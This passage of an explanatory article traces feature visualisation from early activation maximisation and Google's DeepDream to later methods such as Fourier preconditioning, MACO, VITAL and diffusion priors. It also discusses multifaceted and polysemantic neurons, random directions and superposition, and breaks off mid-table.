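These pictures showed only output neurons. For inner layers, Zeiler and Fergus had recently proposed the deconvolutional network, which starts from a real image and works backwards from a layer's output to reconstruct its input. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, except at the ReLUs, this calculation is the same as backpropagating the gradient of a neuron's activation. They pointed out that the gradient can also be computed for layers of any type, so mathematically their own method could be used on inner neurons too.

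In June 2015, the month of Google's "Inceptionism" post, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues applied the optimisation method throughout a network in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. They published one optimised picture for every channel in the network's five convolutional layers, and put nine pictures per unit online for all layers, including the 1,000 outputs.

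They distinguished two ways of studying a network, which match the two objectives in DeepDream's code. A researcher can study a layer's neurons as a group, because they act together on the layers above, or try to interpret each neuron separately. They took the second approach in their pictures, building on Erhan's and Simonyan's work. They cited no work on DeepDream, and the two projects appear to have run in parallel.

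The pictures from AlexNet's relative were also less uniform than those from 2009. Yosinski and colleagues ran the search several times per channel from different random images, and the results varied more in higher layers. They took this variation to indicate which changes in an image a unit tolerates. One channel in the fifth layer, for example, responded to human, cat and lion faces, although ImageNet has no category for faces. They could check this by moving in front of a webcam and watching the live display of activations that they released with the pictures.

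### How Mordvintsev came to DeepDream

By May 2015, maximising one neuron was an established technique, but Mordvintsev says DeepDream began with a different problem, super-resolution, in which a network adds detail to a real image. He was working on computer vision at Google in Zurich, in a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results, according to Miller. In Bailey (2019), *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, he recalls waking from a nightmare and, at two in the morning, trying an experiment he had been considering for a while. The network added details, "but not the ones I expected".

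This purpose helps explain why DeepDream targets a whole layer. Someone who wants to add detail to a photograph has no reason to pick out one neuron, since any pattern the network faintly detects might be worth strengthening. Mordvintsev described the procedure as detecting traces of patterns and amplifying them.

The account is a recollection from more than three years later, and the date of the discovery is uncertain. Miller's *A Google researcher looks into the mind of a computer* puts it in the early hours of 18 May 2015, but Bailey reproduces one of Mordvintsev's images dated 16 May. The two-day difference doesn't affect the order of events.

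In the June post, Mordvintsev and colleagues connected DeepDream to earlier research. They first explained how to produce a picture of a chosen class and pointed to four related works. They then introduced DeepDream as an alternative in which the experimenter doesn't choose which feature to amplify. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar account in their survey, writing that Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation and that DeepDream applied it to all the units of a layer at once. All three survey authors also worked on the 2015 AlexNet pictures, so they have a stake in this history, but Google's researchers also credit the earlier work.

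Near the end of the interview, Bailey suggested that DeepDream had become stale. Mordvintsev replied that he had recently gone back to the same network and found "a beautiful universe of patterns" that it could produce "if you are more selective". He didn't say what he was selecting. The remark fits the move from whole layers to chosen channels, but he was talking about art and may have had other choices in mind as well. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that he had also experimented with selection and got new textures by switching off some of the activations.

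### From the 2015 code to the 2017 article

The program that Mordvintsev and colleagues released in July 2015 let users choose a layer. Mordvintsev's notebook from the following year gave more prominence to individual channels. In the copy posted by izgzhen, the list of contents starts with visualising these channels and their combinations to explore what the network has learned. The notebook links to full galleries of such pictures for GoogLeNet and for VGG16, another ImageNet classifier. The last item on the list is reproducing DeepDream with the same tools.

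A related tutorial on notebook.community follows the same order. It shows several pictures of single channels before introducing the layer objective with the comment "We're not optimizing for a specific feature any more". It then returns to a single channel to fill a photograph with castles. Someone learning from either notebook would see DeepDream as a variation on channel visualisation, although Google published DeepDream first.

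Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in November 2017. In a chart of earlier research, they credited the "core idea" to Erhan and colleagues. They credited the 2015 work by Mordvintsev and colleagues with two techniques for getting clearer pictures: shifting the image slightly at random between steps, and building it up at several sizes.

According to their contribution statement, all the experiments ran on code by Mordvintsev, some of which he had already published. Before the article, he had also discovered that evening out the coarse and fine detail in the gradient radically changed pictures of neurons. Olah worked out a more general way to understand this step, which he and Mordvintsev then developed further. Schubert made the appendix, which covers GoogLeNet's nine Inception modules, from 3a to 5b. The three then refined the code into Lucid, which Google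 released with the March 2018 post.

| Date | Work | What the program maximised |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Erhan and colleagues | One hidden unit |
| December 2011 | Le and colleagues | One neuron that responded to faces |
| December 2013 | Simonyan and colleagues | One class score |
| June 2015 | Yosinski and colleagues | One unit, in any layer |
| June 2015 | Mordvintsev and colleagues, "Inceptionism" post | One class, or a whole layer |
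| July 2015 | Mordvintsev and colleagues, code release | A whole layer |
| 2016 | Mordvintsev's notebook, copied by izgzhen | One channel, a combination of channels, or a whole layer |
| November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | Mostly one channel |
| March 2018 | Lucid, released by Google | Any of these |

### In what sense Google adapted DeepDream

Researchers were using optimisation to visualise single units before DeepDream. DeepDream optimised images for a whole layer instead, and researchers at Google later returned to single units, using techniques developed for DeepDream.

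"Adapted" is therefore accurate for the tools, since Mordvintsev's code, the random shifts and the use of several image sizes all carried over from one project to the next. It is also accurate for the people, because Mordvintsev and Olah worked on both the 2015 post and the 2017 article. The phrase "those same techniques" in the 2018 post need not mean more than this.

The idea of visualising single neurons is older than DeepDream. In 2009, researchers were already choosing one unit, holding the network's weights fixed and changing the image by gradient ascent. Yosinski and colleagues applied this method to the inner layers of an ImageNet classifier without DeepDream, in the same month that Google first described the program.

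Some of the tools for visualising neurons came after DeepDream. Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook introduces a way to adjust coarse and fine detail to improve a picture of a single channel. The notebook's version of DeepDream doesn't use this technique.

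## How the optimised image is kept readable

Gradient ascent on a neuron in a large network produces mostly noise if the image is unconstrained. DeepDream's random shifts and multiple image sizes were early remedies. Later methods limit the noise in other ways, most of which also affect what the picture can show.

### Where the noise comes from

Unconstrained gradient ascent fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that the neuron responds to strongly, which *Feature Visualization* compares to an optical illusion. Tuning the step size doesn't help. A long run brings out some of what the neuron detects, but noise still dominates the image.

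These patterns have a high frequency, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, such as the gradual shading of a sky. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that the gradient often has large high-frequency components. Gradient ascent therefore adds fine detail much faster than broad shapes.

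Part of the cause is the way convolutional networks shrink the image. GoogLeNet's first convolution reduces 224 positions per side to 112 by moving its filters two pixels at a time, a stride of 2. Along a row of pixels, a filter three pixels wide with this stride covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each feed two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 feed only one. If all the weights are 1 and backpropagation gives every output a gradient of 1, the gradient for pixels 2 to 6 is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions this becomes a checkerboard, which is unrelated to what the filter detects.

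Pooling has a similar effect. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so backpropagation sends the whole gradient to that input and none to its neighbours.

*Feature Visualization* acknowledges that this doesn't fully explain the noise. The patterns also seem related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) write in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the noise is less common in networks that resist adversarial examples. Some of the noise therefore probably reflects what an ordinary network has learned.

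### Noise in art and noise in evidence

DeepDream can tolerate a good deal of noise because it starts from a photograph, which already has natural shapes and colours, and because the optimisation run is short. Some extra texture may even improve the picture.

A picture of a neuron usually starts from noise, so everything recognisable in it must come from the optimisation. The researcher wants to know what excites the neuron when the network processes photographs. High-frequency patterns do excite it, but they hardly ever appear in photographs.

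The constraints that remove noise can also add patterns of their own. An artist can use any constraint that makes the picture look better, but a researcher has to ask whether a pattern came from the neuron or from the constraint.

### DeepDream's three tricks

*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* lists three tricks for getting good images.

The first is jitter. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a random whole number of pixels, up to 32 in each direction, and wraps whatever leaves one edge round to the opposite edge. After the step, it shifts the image back. The network's grid doesn't move, so the checkerboard falls on different pixels each time. In the one-dimensional example, a shift of one pixel changes the gradient from 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 to 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, and the two add up to a uniform 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. A shape that excites the neuron wherever it lies still keeps growing.

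The second trick, the normalised step, rescales each step so that colour values change by 1.5 on average for every layer. This does not reduce noise, because it multiplies fine and coarse patterns by the same number.

The third is to work at several image sizes, called octaves in the notebook. The four default sizes increase by a factor of 1.4 in width and height. For the notebook's 1,024 by 575 pixel photograph of clouds, the program starts with a copy of about 373 by 210. After ten steps it subtracts the original photograph from the result, which leaves only the added detail. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next larger copy of the photograph and repeats the process. A shape 50 pixels wide at the smallest size ends up about 137 pixels wide, and the later steps fill in finer features. This produces large shapes that ten steps at full size probably would not.

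### Evening out the gradient

Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook, in the copy posted by izgzhen, applied these ideas to channel 139, starting from noise. Even with three image sizes, the result consisted mostly of high frequencies, so Mordvintsev strengthened the low frequencies in the gradient. The alternative was to add a smoothness term to the objective, which would in effect blur the image a little at each step and let the low frequencies catch up, but this would take more steps.

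He called the technique Laplacian pyramid gradient normalisation. At each step the program does the following:

1. It blurs the gradient with a 5 by 5 filter and halves its width and height.
2. It enlarges this blurred copy again and subtracts it from the original, which leaves the finest detail.
3. It repeats both operations on the blurred copy until it has four bands of detail and a coarse remainder.
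4. It rescales each of the five parts to the same average strength, adds them together and uses the sum as the step.

Suppose the finest band has an average strength of 10 and the coarsest part 0.1. Plain gradient ascent then changes the fine detail 100 times as fast as the broad shapes. After normalisation, both change at the same rate. The notebook produced a smooth picture in a few seconds on a graphics processor, using only ten steps at each size.

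### Ascent in a Fourier basis

*Feature Visualization* explains this result as preconditioning, which means maximising the same objective in different coordinates. Its own method uses Fourier coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and orientations, and the program stores the size of each wave instead of the colour of each pixel. At every step it converts the waves into pixels, runs the network and propagates the gradient back to the wave sizes.

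In photographs, low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones, so the program also scales the waves to have equal energy in the new coordinates. A step of a given size then changes the broad shapes in the image much more than the fine detail.

Fourier coordinates suit images because neighbouring pixels are correlated in much the same way everywhere in a picture, which makes the waves largely uncorrelated with one another. A pixel's red, green and blue values still tend to rise and fall together, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and replaced the three colours with uncorrelated combinations.

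A change of coordinates alters the path of the search but leaves the maxima where they were. Let x be the image, z the new coordinates and M the invertible matrix that converts one into the other, so that x = Mz. If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, a step of gradient ascent on z changes the image by

x ← x + η · MMᵀg

where plain ascent would add η · g. Because M is invertible, MMᵀg is zero only where g is zero, so the two searches can come to rest at exactly the same images. Each image also has the same activation as before, so a maximum is still a maximum.

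An example with two pixels shows how a change of coordinates alters the path. Let x₁ = 3u + v and x₂ = 3u − v, so that u sets the overall brightness and v the contrast between the pixels. Suppose the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels is (1, −0.6) and the step size is 0.1. Plain ascent changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.06), which raises the activation by brightening one pixel and darkening the other. In the new coordinates the gradient is 1.2 for u and 1.6 for v, so the pixels change by (0.52, 0.20). This step also raises the activation, but it brightens both pixels.

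In practice, the path the search takes strongly affects the final image, because a network's response has many local maxima and a change of coordinates can lead the search to a different one. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the Fourier method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards other maxima. Plain ascent was still improving after very long runs, which suggests that it was only slow. But the Fourier method seemed to reduce high frequencies even without any other constraint. If researchers stop before the search has converged, two programs with the same objective can produce different pictures of the same neuron.

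Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged the benefit of Fourier coordinates by eye. They thought the pictures looked much better and developed faster, but warned that a fair comparison was hard because each method has its own settings. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside image-generating networks, uses a related technique. It blurs the gradient strongly at first and less as the run goes on, so that coarse structure forms before detail.

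### The 2017 recipe

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps in these coordinates, compared with 40 steps for a default DeepDream picture. The optimiser is Adam, which adjusts the step for each coordinate according to its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the program transforms the image before the network processes it:

1. It pads the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges.
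2. It shifts the image at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. It scales the image by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. It rotates the image by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. It shifts the image again by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops away the padding.

Unlike the Fourier coordinates, these transformations change the maxima. The program maximises the average activation over many slightly altered versions of the image, so a pattern that excites the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place scores badly. Requiring a pattern to tolerate small changes is fairly mild, since we would expect a neuron that detects eyes to respond to an eye tilted by three degrees.

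### Penalties and learned generators

Other methods penalise high frequencies directly. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced for this purpose in 2015, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |x[i+1, j] − x[i, j]| + |x[i, j+1] − x[i, j]|

The program maximises the activation minus a multiple of the image's total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. In a 4 by 4 image, a checkerboard of 0s and 1s has a total variation of 24, a single sharp edge down the middle has 4, and a plain grey area has 0. The penalty is therefore largest for noise, but it also discourages edges, which many neurons detect. *Hypersolid* (2026) still uses this penalty, together with five image sizes from 28 to 224 pixels, to reconstruct photographs from a network's activations.

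Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. In Fourier terms, it penalises higher-frequency waves more heavily. Blurring also weakens edges, so in 2016 Tyka switched to a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges.

A much stronger constraint is to learn from data what images look like. *Feature Visualization* credits Nguyen and others with introducing such a method in 2016. They used a generator, a second network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The program changes these numbers, instead of the pixels, until the generator's image strongly excites the chosen neuron. Noise largely disappears because the generator rarely produces it.

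Images made with a generator are the most photorealistic, but they are also harder to interpret. If a neuron responds only to a dog's nose and the generator has learned that noses come with faces, the picture will show a whole face, and a viewer can't tell that the nose alone would have activated the neuron just as strongly. The generator may also be unable to produce an unusual pattern that activates the neuron most strongly.

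*Feature Visualization* orders these methods by how strongly they constrain the image. Gradient ascent with no constraint, at one end, produces adversarial noise. A search through real photographs, at the other end, may find images that excite a neuron through something that merely tends to accompany its preferred pattern. A weak constraint leaves artefacts in the picture, while a strong one makes it unclear whether a pattern came from the neuron or from the constraint.

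Even a simple penalty is a prior, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show. Let s(x) be the activation, R(x) the penalty and λ its weight. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) also maximises

exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor acts as an unnormalised probability for each image that doesn't depend on the neuron. With a total variation penalty, smooth images get a high probability, so some of the smoothness in the result comes from the penalty. A generator has the same kind of influence, but it is larger and harder to describe.

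### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

By 2023, the 2017 recipe was failing on newer networks. Fel and colleagues report that no number of transformations made it work. They tested it on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. They made ten pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and averaged the strength of each frequency across the pictures. The pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. They didn't find this excess in pictures made from older convolutional networks such as VGG.

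Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) treats the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests lie. MACO fixes each magnitude at its average over a set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases. This works because people recognise objects mostly from the information in the phases. An edge, for example, appears where the crests of many waves line up. The method also halves the number of values to optimise and needs no penalty weight.

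In 2009, Erhan and colleagues fixed only the norm of the image. Fixing the magnitude of every wave also fixes the norm, because the squared norm is proportional to the sum of the squared magnitudes, and it prevents the program from moving energy into the high frequencies. This constraint excludes most images, so unlike a change of coordinates, it changes which image is best.

MACO takes 256 steps and uses two transformations, random noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. It also averages the gradients over the run to find the areas that mattered most, and makes the rest of the image transparent.

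Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method on three networks, using 500 pictures of output classes. On two automatic measures, MACO's pictures were closer to real photographs of the class. In a third automatic test, six other classifiers assigned 48% to 97% of MACO's pictures to the intended class, against 20% to 64% for the 2017 method. MACO's pictures also helped participants predict a network's response in a study with 174 people. None of the three automatic tests applies to neurons in inner layers, where the right answer is unknown.

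Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's components one after another in tests on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. Lower values in the table's first two columns mean that the pictures are closer to real photographs. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of a classifier's internal activations for two sets of images.

| Method | Distance from photographs of the class | FID | Class score |
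|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| 2017 method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| 2017 method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the class score but made the pictures less like photographs. This trade-off isn't fixed, however, because the complete MACO did better than the complete 2017 method on all three measures.

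Fel and colleagues add that realistic pictures don't necessarily explain a network well. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, an informative picture may have to depart from the spectrum of photographs, which would lower its score on their measures.

### Pictures from vision transformers

Researchers first had to find out which parts of a transformer give readable pictures. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) started with the attention layers, where image patches exchange information through lists of numbers called keys, queries and values. Maximising these gave uninterpretable pictures that looked much the same in early and deep layers. Maximising features in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately, gave more readable pictures. The paper showed each picture next to the photographs that most activated the same feature, as a check on its meaning.

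In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) used this method on five transformers with the same architecture but different training. In early layers, neurons in all five usually responded to simple patterns. In late layers, neurons in three of the models seemed to respond to particular textures. Late-layer neurons in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, seemed to respond to recognisable things, and those in DINOv2 to complex abstract shapes. The neurons were sampled at random, so the pictures were not picked for being the best, but the descriptions are based on visual inspection.

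Zhu and Cangelosi used Fourier coordinates and random transformations to optimise pictures for three convolutional networks and a transformer, with 1,000 steps per picture. For the class "ladybug", the pictures from all four networks showed red and black spots. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse, which they attribute to the way it combines information from the whole image. The excess of high frequencies that Fel and colleagues measured could also be responsible, and judging the pictures by eye can't distinguish between the two explanations.

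A natural spectrum isn't always enough either. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to maximise the summed activation of the six neurons that contributed most to a network's classification of a photograph. They did this for 1,000 photographs and checked whether the network assigned each resulting picture to the same class as the original photograph. The class matched for 92% of the pictures from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but for only 11% of those from a transformer.

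They then replaced the neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, an added network that re-expresses a layer's activations so that only a few features are active at once. The transformer's figure rose to 99%, while ResNet-50's fell to 83%. For this transformer, what was maximised evidently mattered as much as the constraint on the image. But the test measured whether the network recognised the pictures, so it doesn't show that a person could read them.

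### Newer methods and stronger priors

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the picture until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of maximising the chosen unit's activation. The real images are photographs of the class for an output neuron, or the image patches that most excite an inner neuron. Matching the distribution discourages the repeated patterns common in other optimised pictures, because a picture covered in eyes would produce too many high activations in an eye channel. For inner neurons, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, so that grass behind a bird doesn't appear in the picture of a neuron that detects beaks.

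Görgün and colleagues tested the pictures of output classes by using CLIP to classify them. The table gives the percentage that CLIP classified correctly.

| Network | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.11 | 66.62 | 12.87 | 6.73 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.66 | 63.53 | 7.20 | 2.77 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.64 | 58.70 | 9.33 | 4.87 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.78 | 68.17 | 3.93 | 1.67 |
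| ViT-L-32 | 65.83 | 55.97 | 17.53 | 10.30 |

VITAL also got higher ratings in a study with 58 people. Its pictures take longer to make, about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for an inner neuron, compared with 23 to 28 seconds with MACO.

These results also make MACO look weaker than it did in 2023. On FID, the 2017 method beat it for three of the five networks. ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO pictures made from it, whereas in the earlier tests other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the MACO pictures made from a related network. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, which may explain part of the gap, but MACO's advantage depends on the setting.

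VITAL's high scores also need caution, because it copies statistics from real images and its pictures are therefore bound to resemble them. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures more often than it recognised real photographs, which suggests that the test favours pictures that look typical of their class. The test doesn't measure how faithfully the pictures represent the network.

Two methods from 2026 again use learned image generators, this time diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, combine a diffusion model with an autoencoder and edit the autoencoder's compressed code directly, so they don't need a separate search for each image. They report more realistic images and better control of the activation than with a recent alternative.

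Zhou and colleagues add the gradient of the activation to each step of the diffusion model. They aim to sample images that look natural and strongly activate the unit, because the single most probable image can be very unusual. For example, if all 150,528 colour values of an image varied independently around grey with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image would be plain grey, but almost every sample would lie at a distance of about 388 from it.

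The new method was compared with MACO on 100 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features of the network DINOv3. Both methods were first tuned to reach similar average activations, 16.20 for the new method and 16.51 for MACO. This makes the comparison fairer than most, because a method can't gain realism by activating the feature much less. Four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Two AI models also preferred the new method.

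The raters judged whether the pictures had a clear meaning, which may not be the feature's actual meaning. Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior based on natural images can favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses. Their method is also slower than gradient ascent and needs more memory.

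## Whether a neuron is the right thing to visualise

Constraining the image can make a picture of a neuron clearer, but it can't help if the neuron is a poor choice of unit. Explaining a neuron with one picture assumes that the neuron stands for one thing and that one image can show it. Researchers have found exceptions to both assumptions. Some neurons respond to things as unrelated as cats and cars, and others respond to one thing in forms too different to fit in one image.

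### Several facets of one neuron

A neuron's facets are the different kinds of input that excite it. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) give the example of the output neuron for "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of fruit and vegetables and to a shopfront. Ordinary activation maximisation doesn't specify which facet to draw. Nguyen et al. suspected that different areas of the picture therefore develop fragments of different facets, which would explain why many pictures have odd colours and parts that don't fit together.

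Their remedy keeps the objective and changes the starting image. For an output neuron, it works as follows:

1. The program runs the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and records 4,096 activations for each, from the layer just before the class scores.
2. It compresses each list of activations to two numbers, which places similar photographs close together on a map.
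3. It divides the map into ten clusters.
4. It averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and starts gradient ascent from this blurred average.

For "bell pepper", this produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, a group of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", some pictures showed rows of seats and others showed the front of the building. For a neuron in an inner layer, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated it most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed increasingly, at first only in rotation or colour and in later layers in the kind of object.

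The starting image supplies much of the colour and layout, so each picture partly shows what the photographs in its cluster have in common. But the objective can override the starting image. According to the supplement to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), the search for the "ostrich" neuron produced ostriches even when it started from an average of photographs of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes. The search for "bell pepper" produced a whole pepper when it started from a stuffed one. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be a much easier peak to reach. The absence of a facet from the pictures is therefore only weak evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to it.

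### The diversity term

*Feature Visualization* gets different pictures of a unit without choosing a photograph for each. Its method optimises several images together, with a diversity term in the objective that rewards differences between them. Mordvintsev introduced the diversity term and Olah refined it.

To compare two images, the program first makes a table G for each, called a Gram matrix. If a[i, j, z] is the activation of channel z at position (i, j), the entry for channels z and w is

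G[z, w] = Σ a[i, j, z] · a[i, j, w]

where the sum runs over all positions. The entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places, so the table records which patterns occur together but not where. The diversity term is

D = −Σ cos(G_p, G_q)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images p and q. The cosine is 1 if two tables are proportional to each other and 0 if they have nothing in common. Because of the minus sign, D rises as the images become less alike.

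Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In one image, both channels have an activation of 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so all four entries of G are 1. In another image, channel 1 is active only at the first position and channel 2 only at the second, so G has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The cosine between the two matrices is 2/(2√2), or about 0.71, whereas two identical images would give 1. The program can therefore raise D by separating patterns that occurred together, but drawing the same pattern in another place barely raises it.

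Channel 143 in GoogLeNet's module 4a appears to respond mostly to fur, but its ordinary picture contains eyes and downward-curving edges, which could lead a viewer to conclude that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them had a fur-like texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed the preference for fur, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For channel 9 in module 5a, the term produced pictures of several types of ball.

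The term that pushes the pictures to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and separate facets in unnatural ways. For instance, the pictures of channel 9 didn't clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Clusters of real photographs can separate facets better, though they may reveal less about how the network behaves on different data.

### Facets that random starts miss

Running the ordinary search several times from different noise would take less computation. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) showed how this can fail, using a model of a complex cell. Complex cells, found in the visual cortex, respond to stripes at one orientation, wherever the light and dark bands fall. The model's response stayed above 80% of its maximum for every position of the bands, but one position was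 slightly better than the rest. Four of six searches ended at that position, so the pictures hid the cell's most important property, which is that the position of the bands has little effect on its response.

Cadena and colleagues also optimised several images together, but their reward for diversity was the smallest distance between any two of them. If the images form two groups of near-copies, the average distance can still be high, but the smallest distance is close to zero. They increased the reward for diversity as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

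In an early layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, this at least doubled the smallest distance for all 256 units and increased it about 100-fold for some. Units in a network with the same design but random weights tolerated much less variation, so the tolerance came from training. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, no matter how the grid was shifted or turned. A single picture would show the grid at only one angle, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the angle mattered.

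Cadena and colleagues maximised single neurons because a channel objective rewards a pattern at every position, which would hide whether position matters to one neuron. For the same reason, the channel pictures in *Feature Visualization* can't show whether it does.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied the diversity term to channel 55 in module 4e, they got cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars for the same channel. It argues that because whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts appear as distinct elements in the pictures, the channel isn't responding to something that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

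Whether two things are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. Nguyen and colleagues found a neuron near the end of their network whose picture looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that excited it most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so they suggested that it might stand for "something underwater". But it also responded to bells, human faces and trucks, which makes that explanation less convincing. Even when the optimisation started from an average of faces or cars, it produced something like a turtle with goggles. Two methods for tracing which pixels had excited the neuron were also inconclusive.

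People may also fail to recognise what the inputs have in common. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a unit that tracks entropy. Someone who hadn't studied thermodynamics would see it respond to warm systems and to mixing gases, and might conclude that it was polysemantic.

### Directions in activation space

If a single neuron can stand for several things, a combination of neurons may be a better unit. At each position in module 4c, the 512 channels have 512 activations. One can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with 512 dimensions, called activation space. A direction in this space is a list of weights v, one per channel, and the response along it is

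v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃ + …

If two channels have weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and activations of 2 and 1, the response is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A single neuron is the special case where that neuron has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0.

The same method can visualise a direction if the backward pass starts with the direction's weights v instead of a single 1. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, one channel responded to mosaics and another to black and white. Optimising their sum produced a black-and-white mosaic.

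### Are neurons better than random directions?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already questioned whether individual neurons were special. Using a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, they compared the test images that activated single neurons most strongly with those that gave the highest response along random directions in the space of activations. In both networks, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

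They judged this by eye from a few rows of dataset examples, without optimising pictures or counting how often each kind of unit made sense. The digits are also probably an easy case. There are only ten kinds of image, so the ten images that most excite almost any direction are likely to look alike.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judgement by eye with a measurement. The researchers used images in which people had labelled the areas covered by objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each channel, they marked the areas where its activation was in the top 0.5% of all its values, and compared these with the labelled areas. The channel's score for a concept was the overlap divided by the total area the two covered. If the marked area is 100 pixels, the area labelled "lamp" is 150 and they share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A channel counted as a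 detector for a concept if its score over the whole collection exceeded 0.04.

They then replaced the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. This rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it and produce the same outputs. The extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

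The likely reason is that functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which favours aligning features with neurons during training. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) supports this explanation. In two networks, a modified ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, rotation didn't make layers without such a function less interpretable.

The 2013 and 2017 results are compatible, because the images that most excite a random direction can look alike even if the regions where it is active don't match any labelled concept. *Feature Visualization* takes a middle position, reporting from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. The random directions it shows are hand-picked, so they illustrate the claim but don't establish how often random directions seem interpretable.

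Bau and colleagues provide the stronger evidence because they compared the same layer before and after rotation, using a fixed rule. But their method misses concepts that nobody labelled, and it gives each channel only its best-matching concept. A channel that responds to both cats and cars could therefore be labelled a cat detector. Their result shows that neurons are better than randomly chosen directions, but a well-chosen direction could still be better than a neuron.

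### Superposition

*Zoom In* proposes that polysemantic neurons arise from superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over several neurons, presumably so that it can represent more features than it has neurons. "Feature" here means something the network represents, such as a cat face, although researchers have no agreed definition.

A layer with four neurons shows how this could work. Suppose each of six features excites a different pair of neurons, giving both an activation of 1:

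| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
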